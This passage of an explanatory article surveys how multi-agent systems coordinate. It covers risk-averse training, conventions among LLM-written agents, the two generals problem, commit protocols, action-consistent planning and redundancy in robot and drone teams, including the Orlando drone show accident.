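Other-play and the written rule treat a code as either arbitrary or acceptable. Strategic risk aversion instead lets an agent use a code while allowing for the chance that its partner will not. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, score agent i's strategy xᵢ with a risk-adjusted utility:

U^τ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = min over p of [U(xᵢ, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, x₋ᵢ)]

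Here x₋ᵢ is how the partners actually behave, p is some other way they might behave, and U is the ordinary average payoff. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from x₋ᵢ. An imagined adversary changes the partners' behaviour to do as much harm as possible, but is penalised for straying from their actual behaviour. When τ is near zero, the penalty is so large that the agent uses the ordinary average payoff. As τ grows, the agent prepares for the worst its partners might do.

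Suppose Alice is 90% sure that Bob shares her code. Signalling then averages 8. With τ = 0.1, the adversary raises Bob's chance of misreading the light from 10% to about 45%, which cuts the average to about 1. The penalty on the adversary for making this change adds back about 4, for a risk-adjusted value of 5.06, barely above the 5 for removing the wall. Alice therefore needs to be about 90% sure that Bob shares her code for signalling to be the better choice, compared with 75% without the adversary.

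Risk aversion makes an agent hold back only if holding back is safe, and it is not safe for a beam robot whose partner may lift alone. With the same τ, the robot's threshold for joining rises only from 0.375 to about 0.45, and no value of τ raises it above 0.5. Making each robot risk-averse therefore cannot raise its threshold to the pair's threshold of 0.75.

To use the idea in training, Qu and colleagues give each agent an artificial opponent that takes its partner's place. The opponent tries to lower the agent's score while staying close to the partner's current behaviour. They compared this with independent PPO, a common policy-gradient method:

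- In a simplified Overcooked kitchen, all 30 runs of ordinary training produced one agent that avoided moving and left the work to its partner. Two such agents from different runs got little done together. Risk-averse agents shared the work, scored higher and did about as well with strangers as with their own partners.
- In a game of tag, risk-averse pairs of chasers did slightly worse in training but lost much less when the partner or the runner changed.
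- In a simulated warehouse, robots that had trained in a team of four delivered more goods than the ordinary robots when the team grew to ten.
- In debates about school mathematics problems, pairs of small language models both reached the right answer more often, by between 1.7 and 13.8 percentage points.

Qu and colleagues conclude that agents can become more robust without performing worse. They prove that in one class of games, where agents contribute effort to a shared result, the shared reward rises as agents become more risk-averse. This happens because an idle agent has the most to lose if its partner stops working, so a risk-averse agent does some of the work itself.

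That argument works less well for conventions. In the kitchen, each agent was penalized for its own movement, so the agents' goals were not identical and part of the problem was conflict. Extra effort helps with almost any partner, but a signal helps only a partner that knows the code. A risk-averse Alice removes the wall more readily, but she gets no closer to the 10 points possible with a shared code.

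### The price of caution

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much return agents lose through risk aversion in a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. Hares lie near the agents' starting points and stags in the corners. Two agents that meet carrying stags earn 4 each, and two carrying hares earn 2 each. If they carry different animals, the agent with the stag earns nothing and the other earns 2. The most risk-averse teams settled on hares and earned returns of about 20, while less risk-averse teams hunted stags and reached about 60.

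Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner unreliable by sometimes replacing its action with a fixed one, such as always moving in the same direction. The risk-averse teams kept a larger share of the score they had earned without this disturbance. But a team that keeps all of a score of 20 ends up level with a team that keeps a third of 60, so the cautious team does better only if the disturbance removes more than two-thirds of the bolder team's score. Mismatches also do little harm in this game. The two agents together get 8 from stags, 4 from hares and 2 from a mismatch, so attempting a joint stag hunt beats hunting hares on average if it succeeds more than one time in three.

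Caution lowered scores less in their version of Overcooked, where risk-averse teams did about as well as the others in self-play. When the partner deviated 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse teams kept 60% to 80% of their score, while less risk-averse teams kept less than 40%. Each setting in both games had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The payoffs in a single round of Cat and Dog support Hayler and colleagues' view that too much caution does less harm than too little. Removing the wall when a signal would have worked scores 5 points less than signaling, while sending a signal that is misread scores 15 points less than removing the wall. The loss from caution is also known in advance, whereas the chance that a stranger uses the same code usually is not.

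Risking a misunderstanding can be worthwhile when agents play together repeatedly. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice can signal in the first round and let Bob guess. Both learn from the score what the signal meant, and if Alice keeps to the same code, they can earn 10 points in each of the other nine rounds. Their total score then averages 90, and is 80 if the first guess is wrong, compared with 50 if Alice always reveals the answer. Signaling has the higher average in any game of three or more rounds, and from five rounds on it scores higher even after a wrong first guess. Without the rule, GPT-5.2's text agents fell below the safe score in 16% of games but averaged 33 points more than with it.

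A rule against arbitrary conventions can also break one that already works. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs written by different models mostly arrived at the same alphabetical code, which scores 10. A safe move scores 8 and a mismatch scores 0, so the code beats the safe move if it succeeds more than 80% of the time, and the programs failed in only 3% of games. Adding the rule raised failures to 16% and brought the average score below 8. Some programs had dropped the code without reliably switching to the safe move.

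Caution also does not always lead agents to a safe default. Without the rule, Grok's text agents collapsed the bridge in about 14% of Brittle Bridge games and averaged −150. With it, they never collapsed the bridge and the average improved to −16, but the failure rate rose to 30% because the agents often stood waiting for each other. The failure rate counts long waits and collapses alike, so a designer who looked only at that number would have rejected the rule.

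### Finding out what a partner can do

Sriraman and colleagues train agents to discover which conventions a partner can follow, so that they need neither trust a code blindly nor avoid codes altogether. They first train many agents in self-play, pair them all with one another and group those that work well together. They then train a second set, each able to adapt to only some of those groups' conventions. The final agent practises with both sets. It learns to try a good convention, watch the response, and fall back on one the partner knows if the first attempt fails.

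In experiments, these agents did better than earlier methods with partners that could follow several conventions. But each time an agent tries a convention, it risks a mismatch. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, a wrong guess loses 10 points, which nine good rounds can make up. If it lost 1,000, the rest of a ten-round game could not make up the loss. The agents would then need a harmless way to learn which convention a partner follows, such as testing the carrying direction on an empty frame before lifting the beam.

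More capable language models may already do some of this. Chirra and colleagues gave newer models tools to run and revise their programs, using only self-play results as feedback. In the two Overcooked V2 layouts where partners must form a convention during play, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 172 and 218 when paired with programs from other runs, while other-play averaged −3 and −11. Programs by different model families also worked well together. Hayler and colleagues had used older models and let them write each program only once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from revision. The newer experiments used Overcooked V2, Yokai and Hanabi, so they do not show whether the same agents would give up 5 points to remove the wall.

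Chirra and colleagues also tried giving the agents a convention. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Experienced players often agree beforehand on what hints mean. When coding agents received a written set of these conventions, the programs they wrote did better than existing methods with a bot that follows the same set, though they did not match the best methods in self-play. The researchers also trained agents in self-play while nudging them towards the moves those programs would choose. These agents nearly matched the best self-play scores and did best with both that bot and bots trained on human games.

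## Getting agents to agree before they act

Agents that share a convention can match their actions without communicating, but agents that can communicate can agree on a plan more directly. For example, one robot announces "lift at noon" and the other follows. This can fail if the announcement never arrives, or if the robots have seen different things and settled on different plans.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

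In 1978, the computer scientist Jim Gray described the problem of lost messages with a story about two generals. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. They will win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may never arrive. They start with no plan to attack, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

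In *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, Halpern (2018) treats the generals as one team playing against nature. They get a high payoff (S) if both attack, a middling one (D) if neither does and a low one (F) if only one does. Two robots with a heavy beam to move and an unreliable radio face the same payoffs, so they have the same problem.

Suppose robot A sends robot B the message "lift at noon" and it arrives. A cannot tell whether B received it, so A would risk lifting alone. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B has the order, but B cannot tell whether A received the acknowledgement. Without it, A would not lift, so B would also risk lifting alone. If A then acknowledges the acknowledgement, A cannot tell whether that message arrived. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the latest one never knows whether it arrived.

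### Why no exchange of messages is enough

A cleverer protocol would not help either. Suppose one sometimes led the robots to lift and guaranteed that they would either both lift or both wait.

1. Of all the ways events could unfold in which both robots lift, take one in which the fewest messages arrive before the lift.
2. At least one message must arrive, because robots that hear nothing do not lift.
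3. Now imagine the same events, except that the last message to arrive gets lost, along with anything sent after it.
4. The sender of that message sees no difference, so it still lifts.
5. The protocol guarantees that they lift together, so the receiver must lift too.
6. Both robots have now lifted after fewer messages, which contradicts the first step.

The proof holds however rarely messages get lost, so even a radio that drops one message in a billion rules out a guarantee. The robots cannot be certain even when every message arrives, because they have to allow for the possibility that one did not.

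### What common knowledge has to do with it

Halpern and Moses explain the problem in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They prove two results that together rule out a guaranteed joint attack.

The first is that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. If A attacks, B must also be attacking in every situation that A cannot tell apart from the real one, so A knows that both are attacking, and B knows it for the same reason. Since this holds whenever they attack, each also knows that the other knows, and the reasoning repeats at every level.

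The second result is that messages cannot create common knowledge when delivery is uncertain. A fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages arriving. Each delivered message adds at most one layer, such as "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many. Generals who hear nothing do not attack, so an attack can never become common knowledge, and generals who insist on a guarantee never attack.

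The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Each agent follows fixed rules, so its behaviour depends only on what it has observed and what its clock shows.
- At any moment, it is possible that no further messages will arrive.
- An agent that hears nothing has to consider it possible that none of its own messages arrived.
- Agents that receive no messages do not attempt the joint action.

Halpern and Moses show that the result holds even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time. When message delivery is uncertain, no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too.

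Dropping the last assumption avoids the problem. If a designer programs both robots to lift every day at noon, they need synchronized clocks but no messages. However, robots following a fixed schedule cannot respond to anything they learn later, such as that a person is standing in the way.

Guaranteed delivery can also solve the problem, but not on its own. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes a channel that always delivers within a known time limit, though the exact delay is uncertain. If Alice sends Bob a message without saying when she sent it, each further layer of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another full time limit to establish, so the message never becomes common knowledge, even if the limit is a nanosecond. If Alice and Bob share a clock and she includes the sending time, the message becomes common knowledge as soon as the limit has passed.

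So an order to robots should give a start time far enough ahead. Suppose messages always arrive within 50 milliseconds and the robots' clocks differ by at most 5. If the order sets the lift for at least 55 milliseconds after it is sent, it will arrive in time, and the robots will start within 5 milliseconds of each other. That is close enough for most beams, though common knowledge requires perfect simultaneity. Fagin and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement this way as one answer to the paradox that coordination seems to need common knowledge yet happens all the time.

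### What 10% message loss does

Most radios cannot guarantee delivery, so a designer has to accept some risk that only some of the robots will act. The size of that risk depends heavily on how the robots use their messages.

Suppose each message gets lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A sends an order, B acknowledges it, A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on, for a fixed number k of acknowledgements. Each robot lifts only if it has received every message it was due. Both lift if all k + 1 messages arrive, which has probability 0.9ᵏ⁺¹. One robot lifts alone if only the last message is lost, which has probability 0.9ᵏ × 0.1. If an earlier message is lost, neither robot lifts.

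| Acknowledgements | Both lift | One lifts alone | Neither lifts | Average payoff, F = −10 | Average payoff, F = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 7.4 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 72.9% | 8.1% | 19% | 6.9 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 31.4% | 3.5% | 65.1% | 4.1 | 1.0 |

Successful lifts are nine times as common as splits in every row. Acknowledgements make splits rarer only by making the robots attempt the lift less often. With F = −10, attempting the lift is better than waiting if successes are more than 1.5 times as common as splits, so every acknowledgement makes the team worse off. With F = −100, successes would have to be more than 12.75 times as common, so attempting the lift is worse than waiting however many acknowledgements the robots use. Each additional acknowledgement brings the average payoff closer to the 2 for waiting, but the payoff never reaches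 it.

Sending several copies of one order works much better. *Simple Majority Consensus in Networks with Unreliable Communication* (Tamir, Livshits and Shadmi, 2021) describes a protocol in which the first general sends several messengers and attacks at the stated time without waiting for a reply. The second attacks if any messenger arrives. If the robots send three copies and each has a 10% chance of being lost, all three are lost with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. The robots then lift together 99.9% of the time, for an average payoff of 9.98 if F is −10 and 9.89 if it is −100.

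A designer can choose how many copies to send to keep the risk of a split below a set limit. Four copies reduce the risk to one in 10,000 and six to one in a million. If the radio loses half of all messages, it takes ten copies to bring the risk down to about 0.1%. Larger teams also need more copies, because an order has to reach everyone. When one robot sends three copies to each of nine partners, at least one partner misses the order about 0.9% of the time. A fourth copy cuts this to about 0.09%.

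These figures assume that messages are lost independently. Halpern warns that congestion often causes messages to fail and that its probability is extremely difficult to estimate. Suppose the radio still loses 10% of messages overall, but 1% of the time it is jammed and loses everything. With three copies, the split risk is then about 1.1%, roughly ten times the earlier figure, and sending more copies during the same jam cannot reduce it below 1%. Spreading the copies over time helps if jams are short, and a second channel, such as a flashing light, helps if they are long.

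Very large teams can agree without a leader, even when the network loses many messages. Tamir and colleagues analyze a protocol in which, in each round, every agent sends its current choice to all the others, then adopts the most common choice among the messages it receives. At any constant loss rate below 100%, the probability that all agents agree after three rounds approaches 1 as the team grows. If the agents start almost evenly divided, they may settle on the choice that slightly fewer of them preferred. The proof applies as team size grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for a team of ten.

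### Two-phase commit

A one-way order is enough only if the partner is always ready. If B's battery may be flat, A needs to hear from B before deciding.

Database designers have a similar problem. A bank transfer may take money out of an account on one computer and add it to an account on another, and it must not stop halfway. The usual solution is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, treat as the classic protocol for such agreements. One computer acts as coordinator and the others as participants:

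1. **Prepare.** The coordinator asks every participant to get ready to make its change.
2. **Vote.** Each participant checks whether it can make the change. If it can, it saves everything it would need to complete or undo the change, even after a crash, and votes yes. Otherwise it votes no.
3. **Commit or abort.** If every vote is yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells the participants to make their changes. If any participant votes no or fails to answer in time, the coordinator tells them to abort.

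This avoids split decisions because only the coordinator decides. A participant that has voted yes can no longer commit or abort on its own. If it does not hear the decision, it waits and asks again, so a lost message causes a delay instead of a disagreement.

Two-phase commit is consistent with the theorem because it does not guarantee that all participants act at the same time, or even that they all eventually finish. Halpern and Moses describe a "window of vulnerability" during which some computers have recorded a transaction and others have not. A database can usually tolerate this for a moment, but two robots cannot if one starts lifting while the other is still waiting for the decision.

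If two robots send each message once and then lift at a fixed time, two-phase commit is the chain with two acknowledgements. At 10% loss, they lift together 72.9% of the time, and one lifts alone 8.1% of the time. Only the loss of the commit message can cause a lone lift, so it is the first message to repeat. Sending three copies of it reduces lone lifts to about 0.08%, but the robots still do nothing 19% of the time because a request or a vote got lost. Sending three copies of every message raises joint lifts to 99.7%, with lone lifts at 0.1%.

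### When the coordinator fails

Two-phase commit can leave participants waiting indefinitely. Suppose a participant votes yes and the coordinator then crashes. The participant cannot commit, because another participant may have voted no. It cannot abort either, because the coordinator may already have sent another participant a commit message.

The participants can ask one another what they have heard. If all of them are still working and none has received a commit message, they can safely abort. But if a participant crashed at the same time as the coordinator, it may have been the only one to receive the decision and act on it. The paper on the database *Consus* (2016) makes the same distinction: the protocol becomes unavailable when the coordinator fails, and breaks down entirely if a server fails at the same time.

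When a beam is still on the ground, waiting is needlessly cautious, and the robots may not even get D if they cannot do other work while they wait.

Gray and Lamport's remedy, Paxos Commit, replaces the single coordinator with several and can continue as long as a majority of them are working. It can tolerate one failure with three coordinators and two with five. When nothing fails, Paxos Commit can be as fast as two-phase commit, but it needs more messages.

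Another remedy, three-phase commit, adds a step between the vote and the decision. As *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains, the coordinator sends a "pre-commit" message and waits for everyone to acknowledge it. The decision is to commit once the coordinator has all the acknowledgements, and to abort if it crashes before receiving them. *The Computer System Trail* says it is often better to use ordinary two-phase commit with participants that rarely fail, such as groups of machines that back one another up. According to *Consus*, the database Spanner works this way.

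Three-phase commit also has a risk that matters more for robots than for databases. If the network splits in two after only some participants have received the pre-commit message, one side may commit while the other aborts. When conflicting decisions would be worse than a delay, a protocol that waits is safer.

Agents can also agree without a coordinator if messages arrive reliably and the agents work in synchronized rounds. Halpern describes a protocol for teams in which up to t agents may crash. If robots use it to coordinate a lift, each robot reports in the first round whether it is ready, and in each of the next t rounds it passes on everything it has heard. After t + 1 rounds, a robot holds back if it has heard that any robot is not ready. A report that first reaches a robot in the last round has passed through t + 1 different robots. At most t of them can have crashed, so at least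 one sent it to every robot.

All the working robots therefore make the same decision, but a crashed robot still won't lift, so the protocol is useful only for a team with spare members. It also depends on the rounds, because if messages can take any length of time, no protocol with fixed rules can guarantee agreement when even one agent might crash. The others cannot tell whether a silent agent has crashed or is just slow.

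### Why a lift can fail after everyone votes yes

A database participant does nearly all of its work before it votes. By then the new data is on disk, so if the machine crashes, it can restart and finish. A robot can check its battery, test its grip and look for obstacles before voting, but it cannot do the lifting in advance. Its yes vote is a prediction, which may be wrong because a motor seizes or a person steps into the path.

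Suppose every message arrives and each robot that votes yes then independently does its part with probability 0.98. Two robots succeed 96% of the time, which is above the break-even probability even for F = −100. Ten robots succeed only 82% of the time, well below the 92.7% they need. Better communication cannot raise that success rate. Each robot would have to do its part at least 99.2% of the time after voting yes, which is also the requirement when ten robots choose independently whether to lift.

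A vote also becomes less reliable with time. A path that was clear at the vote may be blocked ten seconds later, so robots should vote as late as they can while leaving time to send the messages. Sending extra copies of the commit message requires an earlier vote. If the copies take two seconds, the designer has to weigh the lower risk of losing the message against the greater risk that something changes in those two seconds.

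Software agents can sometimes commit joint actions the way databases do. For example, two coding agents can each prepare a change in a separate copy of a program, test the combined result, and merge both changes or neither. Other actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed however well the agent prepares them. When a joint task mixes both kinds of action, the agents should complete the reversible parts before they vote and leave the irreversible ones until after the decision. The team also needs a way to limit the damage if only some of the irreversible actions succeed.

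### Sensible plans that do not fit together

Agents can choose mismatched actions even when no message gets lost. A robot may collect far more camera data than it can send, so its partner must plan without some of it. Each robot then picks the best joint action based on its own data and carries out its part of that action.

Suppose two robots, A and B, have lifted a beam and can carry it left or right. The left route is shorter, and worth choosing if it is more than 80% likely to be clear. Both robots start with an estimate of 85%. Each then takes one camera reading, which is wrong a quarter of the time, independently of the other's. A's camera shows a clear route, which raises its estimate to 94%, so it plans for both robots to go left. B's camera shows an obstacle, which lowers its estimate to 65%, so it plans for both to go right. The beam falls because A goes left and B goes right, a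 combination that neither robot planned.

*Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Shimron and colleagues, 2024) points out that the robots can avoid this without identical information, as long as they have action consistency, which means that both select the same joint action. One robot can be 94% sure and the other 86% sure, provided both choose left.

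Their method, VerifyAC, lets a robot test for action consistency without sending anything. Robot A makes three checks:

1. It finds the best joint action given everything it has observed.
2. It goes through every observation that B might have made but not shared, and works out what B would choose in each case.
3. It goes through every observation that A itself might have made, as far as B knows, and works out what B would expect A to choose in each case.

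If the same joint action comes out best in every check, A can act on it. The second check shows A that B will choose the same action. The third is needed because B does not know what A saw and must be equally sure of A's choice.

In the example, the second and third checks fail because a clear reading favours left and a blocked one favours right. If the robots had started 95% sure that the left route was clear, all three checks would pass. Even a robot whose camera showed an obstacle would be 86% sure, so both would go left without exchanging a message.

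Three checks are enough, even though common knowledge has endless layers, because the second and third use only information that both robots already share. Both can therefore do the same calculations and get the same result. When the checks pass, it is common knowledge that both will choose that action, and neither needs to send a message.

### When EnforceAC sends a message

If VerifyAC fails, a second procedure called EnforceAC makes the robots share data and run the checks again. A sends B some of its unshared observations in either of two cases:

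- The third check does not favour A's chosen action in every case, which means that B cannot be sure what A will do.
- The second check always favours the same action, but it is not the one A chose.

When A needs information from B, B can tell without being asked because it runs the same checks from its own side.

In the beam example, both robots send their camera readings. One clear reading and one blocked reading cancel out, which puts both robots back at 85%, so they go left together. The robots can stop sharing as soon as the remaining data cannot change either robot's choice, though in the worst case they share all their data.

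The action they agree on is the best one given what each robot knows, but it may not be the best given everything they know together. Suppose they start 95% sure that the left route is clear, and then both cameras show an obstacle. Each robot, using only its own reading, is still 86% sure, so both go left without sending anything. If they had pooled their readings, they would have been only 68% sure and would have gone right. Kundu and colleagues do not claim that their method matches full sharing. Its advantage over a fixed rule such as "always go left" is that the choice still depends on what the robots have seen.

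### A simulated search for victims

Kundu and colleagues tested the method with two simulated robots searching a disaster area for victims. The area was a grid, and each robot observed the cell it was in, with a 25% chance of a wrong reading. At each of 200 steps, each robot planned one move to reduce their uncertainty about where the victims were. The researchers used three sets of starting beliefs and repeated each case ten times.

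| Method | Messages, as a share of full communication | Steps with inconsistent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100% | 0% |
| EnforceAC | About 60% | 0% |
| Relaxed EnforceAC, loosest setting | 42% to 44% | 0% to 1% |
| Share nothing | 0% | 87% to 90% |

The relaxed version can accept an action that is likely enough to be the partner's choice, even if some possible observations favour a different one. It therefore sends fewer messages but occasionally gets the choice wrong.

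The researchers also blocked communication during 30 of the 200 steps. Robots using EnforceAC then made inconsistent choices in about 8% of all steps, compared with 10.5% for robots that tried to share everything. Neither method led to inconsistent choices without blocking, so with EnforceAC the robots disagreed in about 16 of the 30 blocked steps, or roughly half.

A designer could reduce these mismatches by having the robots agree in advance to use the safe default whenever the checks fail and no message can get through. Both robots know when the checks have failed, so this works if the whole channel goes down and they both notice. If only one message is lost, one robot may think the exchange succeeded while the other does not, and they face the two generals' problem again.

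The simulation does not show how much damage the mismatches would do. Inconsistent choices made the search less efficient in the simulation, but two robots carrying a beam could drop it. Consistent choices do not guarantee success either, since both robots may agree on a route that turns out to be blocked.

Sending fewer messages also takes more computing. EnforceAC took 13 to 18 seconds for a run that took just over one second with full sharing. The longer the robots go without sharing, the more possible histories they have to check. With two possible readings per step, there are 32 histories after five steps and about a million after twenty. The relaxed version goes longer between messages, and at its loosest setting one group of runs averaged 409 seconds. A simplified form that checks only some of the possible observations cut this to 147 seconds.

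### Tests with data from real robots

The second set of tests used camera data from real wheeled robots mapping an indoor space while tracking their own positions. There were too many possible camera observations to check them all, so Kundu and colleagues used the relaxed version with a random sample. They ran each setting 30 times.

| Method | Rounds of communication | Visual data sent, as a share of full sharing | Planning sessions with inconsistent choices |
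|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 24.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Relaxed EnforceAC, strictest setting | 15.5 | 82% | 24% |
| Relaxed EnforceAC, middle setting | 14.3 | 78% | 25% |
| Relaxed EnforceAC, loosest setting | 13.8 | 76% | 31% |
| Share nothing | 0 | 0% | 38% |

These results are much weaker than those from the grid. The strictest setting saved about a third of the communication rounds but less than a fifth of the data, and the robots still made inconsistent choices in nearly a quarter of planning sessions. If every consistent choice led to success and every inconsistent one to partial execution, successes would be about 3.2 times as common as partial executions. That ratio would be high enough for the beam with F = −10, but far too low with F = −100. For a task with a severe penalty, sharing everything would be better if the radio can carry it.

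The full version's guarantees cover only two robots, and Kundu and colleagues leave larger teams to future work. The guarantees also require each robot to know how its partner's sensors work and what actions the partner has already taken. Messages must arrive instantly and without errors, so EnforceAC handles different observations but not lost messages. A team with both problems would still need to send repeated copies of its messages, and would still face a small risk that one robot changes its plan after an exchange while the other does not.

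## Limiting the damage when only some agents act

Robots that repeat their messages and share their observations will still sometimes fail to act together, because a motor can seize after they have all agreed. A designer can prepare for this by making partial execution less harmful, adding spare agents, and blocking the start until every agent has confirmed the same plan. The agents can also commit in small, reversible steps and follow preset rules about who may call off the attempt and until when.

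### Making partial execution less harmful

The most direct remedy is to raise F, the payoff when only some agents act. Robots carrying a beam can hold it at knee height instead of shoulder height, keep people out of the way, or attach a safety line that catches the beam if one robot lets go.

Suppose two robots succeed 90% of the time, with a payoff of 10 for success and −100 for a fall. An attempt then averages −1. A safety line that raises the payoff of a fall to −10 brings the average to 8. Raising the success rate to 99% without the line would be only slightly better, at 8.9. The line also helps if the designer has overestimated the robots. If they succeed only half the time, an attempt averages 0 with the line and −45 without it.

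Software agents can have a limit on how much they spend, delete or send before a person must approve more. The limit has to stop the agents automatically, because software can do a lot of damage before people work out what has gone wrong.

### Adding spare agents

A team with spare agents can finish the job even if some members do nothing. Suppose each of ten robots does its part with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All ten act only 60% of the time. Exactly nine act 31.5% of the time and exactly eight act 7.5% of the time, so at least eight act 98.8% of the time.

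| Robots needed, out of ten | Chance of success | Average payoff, F = −10 | Average payoff, F = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 1.97 | −34.1 |
| 9 | 91.4% | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 98.8% | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.9 |

Leaving the beam on the ground earns a reward of 2. If the lift needs all ten robots, the expected reward for attempting it is slightly less than 2, even with the milder penalty. With the severe penalty, attempting the lift is still worse than leaving the beam if there is one spare robot, but better if there are two.

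The robots need extra strength for this to work. For eight to hold the beam, each must be able to carry an eighth of the weight instead of a tenth, which is 25% more. If the beam needs ten robots at full strength, the designer has to add robots instead. An eleventh raises the chance of success to 89.8%, a twelfth to 98.0% and a thirteenth to 99.7%.

These figures assume that the robots fail independently. If a fault such as a wrong plan file disables the whole team 1% of the time, no number of spares can raise the success rate above 99%.

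Spare agents also compensate only for agents that do nothing. A robot that pulls the wrong way can bring the beam down no matter how many others pull the right way, and adding robots makes such a mistake more likely. If each robot has a 0.5% chance of pulling the wrong way, at least one does in 4.9% of lifts with ten robots and 5.8% with twelve.

### Carrying a load after a robot fails

Quan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Organizing Aerial Swarm Robotics for Resilient Load Transportation*, tested the idea of spare agents outdoors with teams of drones carrying a load hung from cables. They based their control method on the way table legs share a weight. Each drone's software acts as if springs and dampers connected the drone to a virtual point, and the virtual points to one another. A drone needs to know only where its neighbours and the load are, so the drones don't have to exchange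 messages. If one drops out, the forces on the others no longer balance, and they move into a new arrangement that shares the load again.

Quan and colleagues flew teams of four, five and six drones. In one flight, five drones raised a 5 kg load to 15 metres and set it down on a second-floor terrace about 34 metres away, in a moderate breeze. In another, four drones carried 4 kg on cables ranging from 3 to 4.5 metres. Teams of six succeeded 94% of the time in tests that included the failure of one drone, lost connections, a 25% change in the load and 40% uncertainty about cable length.

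The 94% covers all these problems together, so the success rate after losing a drone could be higher or lower. If a dropped load had a payoff of −100, 94% would barely exceed the break-even probability of 92.7%. But the researchers introduced these faults deliberately, and drones in ordinary use should encounter them less often.

The remaining drones also need spare thrust. Five drones carrying a 5 kg load together hold about 1 kg each, and if one fails, the other four have to hold 1.25 kg each.

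*Cooperative Transportation using Multiple Single-Rotor Robots and Decentralized Control for Unknown Payloads* (2021) describes a more tightly connected team, in which eight single-rotor robots attach directly to a payload that is 1.6 metres long and weighs about 1.9 kg without the robots and battery. In some flights the payload's weight was off-centre and one robot stopped producing thrust. A single flight controller on the payload calculated the commands for all eight robots, so these flights tested the loss of a rotor but not of a message. In *Scratch Team of Single-Rotor Robots and Decentralized Cooperative Transportation with Robot Failure* (2023), Oishi, Amano and Jimbo demonstrated the approach with a team of three types of robot, which could still carry a payload of about 3 kg after one robot failed.

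Extra robots can also help a team withstand disturbances when no robot has failed. In *Learning Decentralized Multi-Biped Control for Payload Transport* (2024), two-legged robots carried loads of 20 to 80 kg while forces of up to 100 newtons pushed on the carrier. Failures fell sharply as the team grew and nearly disappeared in the largest teams.

### Checking that everyone has the same plan

Spares help little when agents carry out different plans. A start interlock deals with this by keeping the whole team still until every agent has confirmed the same plan. In two-phase commit, a coordinator checks whether each participant is ready, but a robot can be ready to carry out the wrong plan.

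Something like this seems to have happened at a drone show run by Sky Elements in Orlando, Florida, on December 21, 2024. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the crew had set out 500 drones beside a lake. About five were not accepting the launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show. They then restarted the whole fleet, removed the two drones whose systems did not show green, armed the rest, and began the countdown.

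The drones rose unevenly. As they moved to their first positions, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. Investigators found that the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths. The NTSB does not specify whether the whole fleet lacked the file or only some of the drones did. Either way, the green lights did not show that the drones had the right flight paths.

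An interlock should check the plan itself. Each agent can compute a hash of its plan file, a short code that almost always differs if anything in the file differs. The team can start only if every hash matches the hash of the intended plan. Checking that the agents' hashes match one another is not enough, because all the agents might have the same outdated file.

A file can be identical on every drone and still be wrong for the site. In Orlando, the show's position was also rotated by 7 degrees, which put the virtual fence meant to contain the drones too close to the audience. The crew had set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre. Comparing codes would not have caught a misplaced fence that every drone had received, so the crew would have needed to check the fence against the site separately.

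Sky Elements proposed more time on site before each show, extra training, and a requirement that the chief pilot or a deputy verify every step. These changes rely on people noticing a missed step, often under time pressure, whereas an automatic interlock would have prevented the drones from arming.

An interlock can also make a team too cautious. Suppose a lift would succeed 90% of the time, and the interlock stops 80% of the lifts that would fail. With the original beam payoffs, the interlock saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 12, or 0.96 per attempt. Blocking a good lift loses 8, so the interlock is worthwhile only if it blocks fewer than about 13% of good lifts. The limit is higher if the robots can fix the problem and try again.

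Large teams can exceed that limit. If each of ten robots fails to confirm 2% of the time for some trivial reason, an interlock that needs all ten blocks 18% of lifts. If eight robots are enough for the lift, the designer can let up to two that fail to confirm stand aside, and the interlock then blocks only about one lift in a thousand. The robots that stand aside must be unable to join in later, and each one leaves the team with one fewer spare.

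### Committing in small steps

An interlock cannot detect a motor that will seize under load. The robots can check for this by raising the beam one centimetre and pausing before they lift it higher.

Suppose one lift in ten would fail, and the test lift reveals 80% of those failures while the beam is still low enough to set down safely. A failed test lift leaves the robots with 1 instead of 2, because it wastes some time. The table compares the average payoffs:

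| | F = −10 | F = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift in one go | 8.0 | −1.0 |
| Test lift first | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Leave the beam alone | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With the severe penalty, the attempt is worth making only with the test lift. With the mild penalty, the test lift adds about 0.9 to the payoff, so it isn't worth doing if the delay reduces the payoff by more than that.

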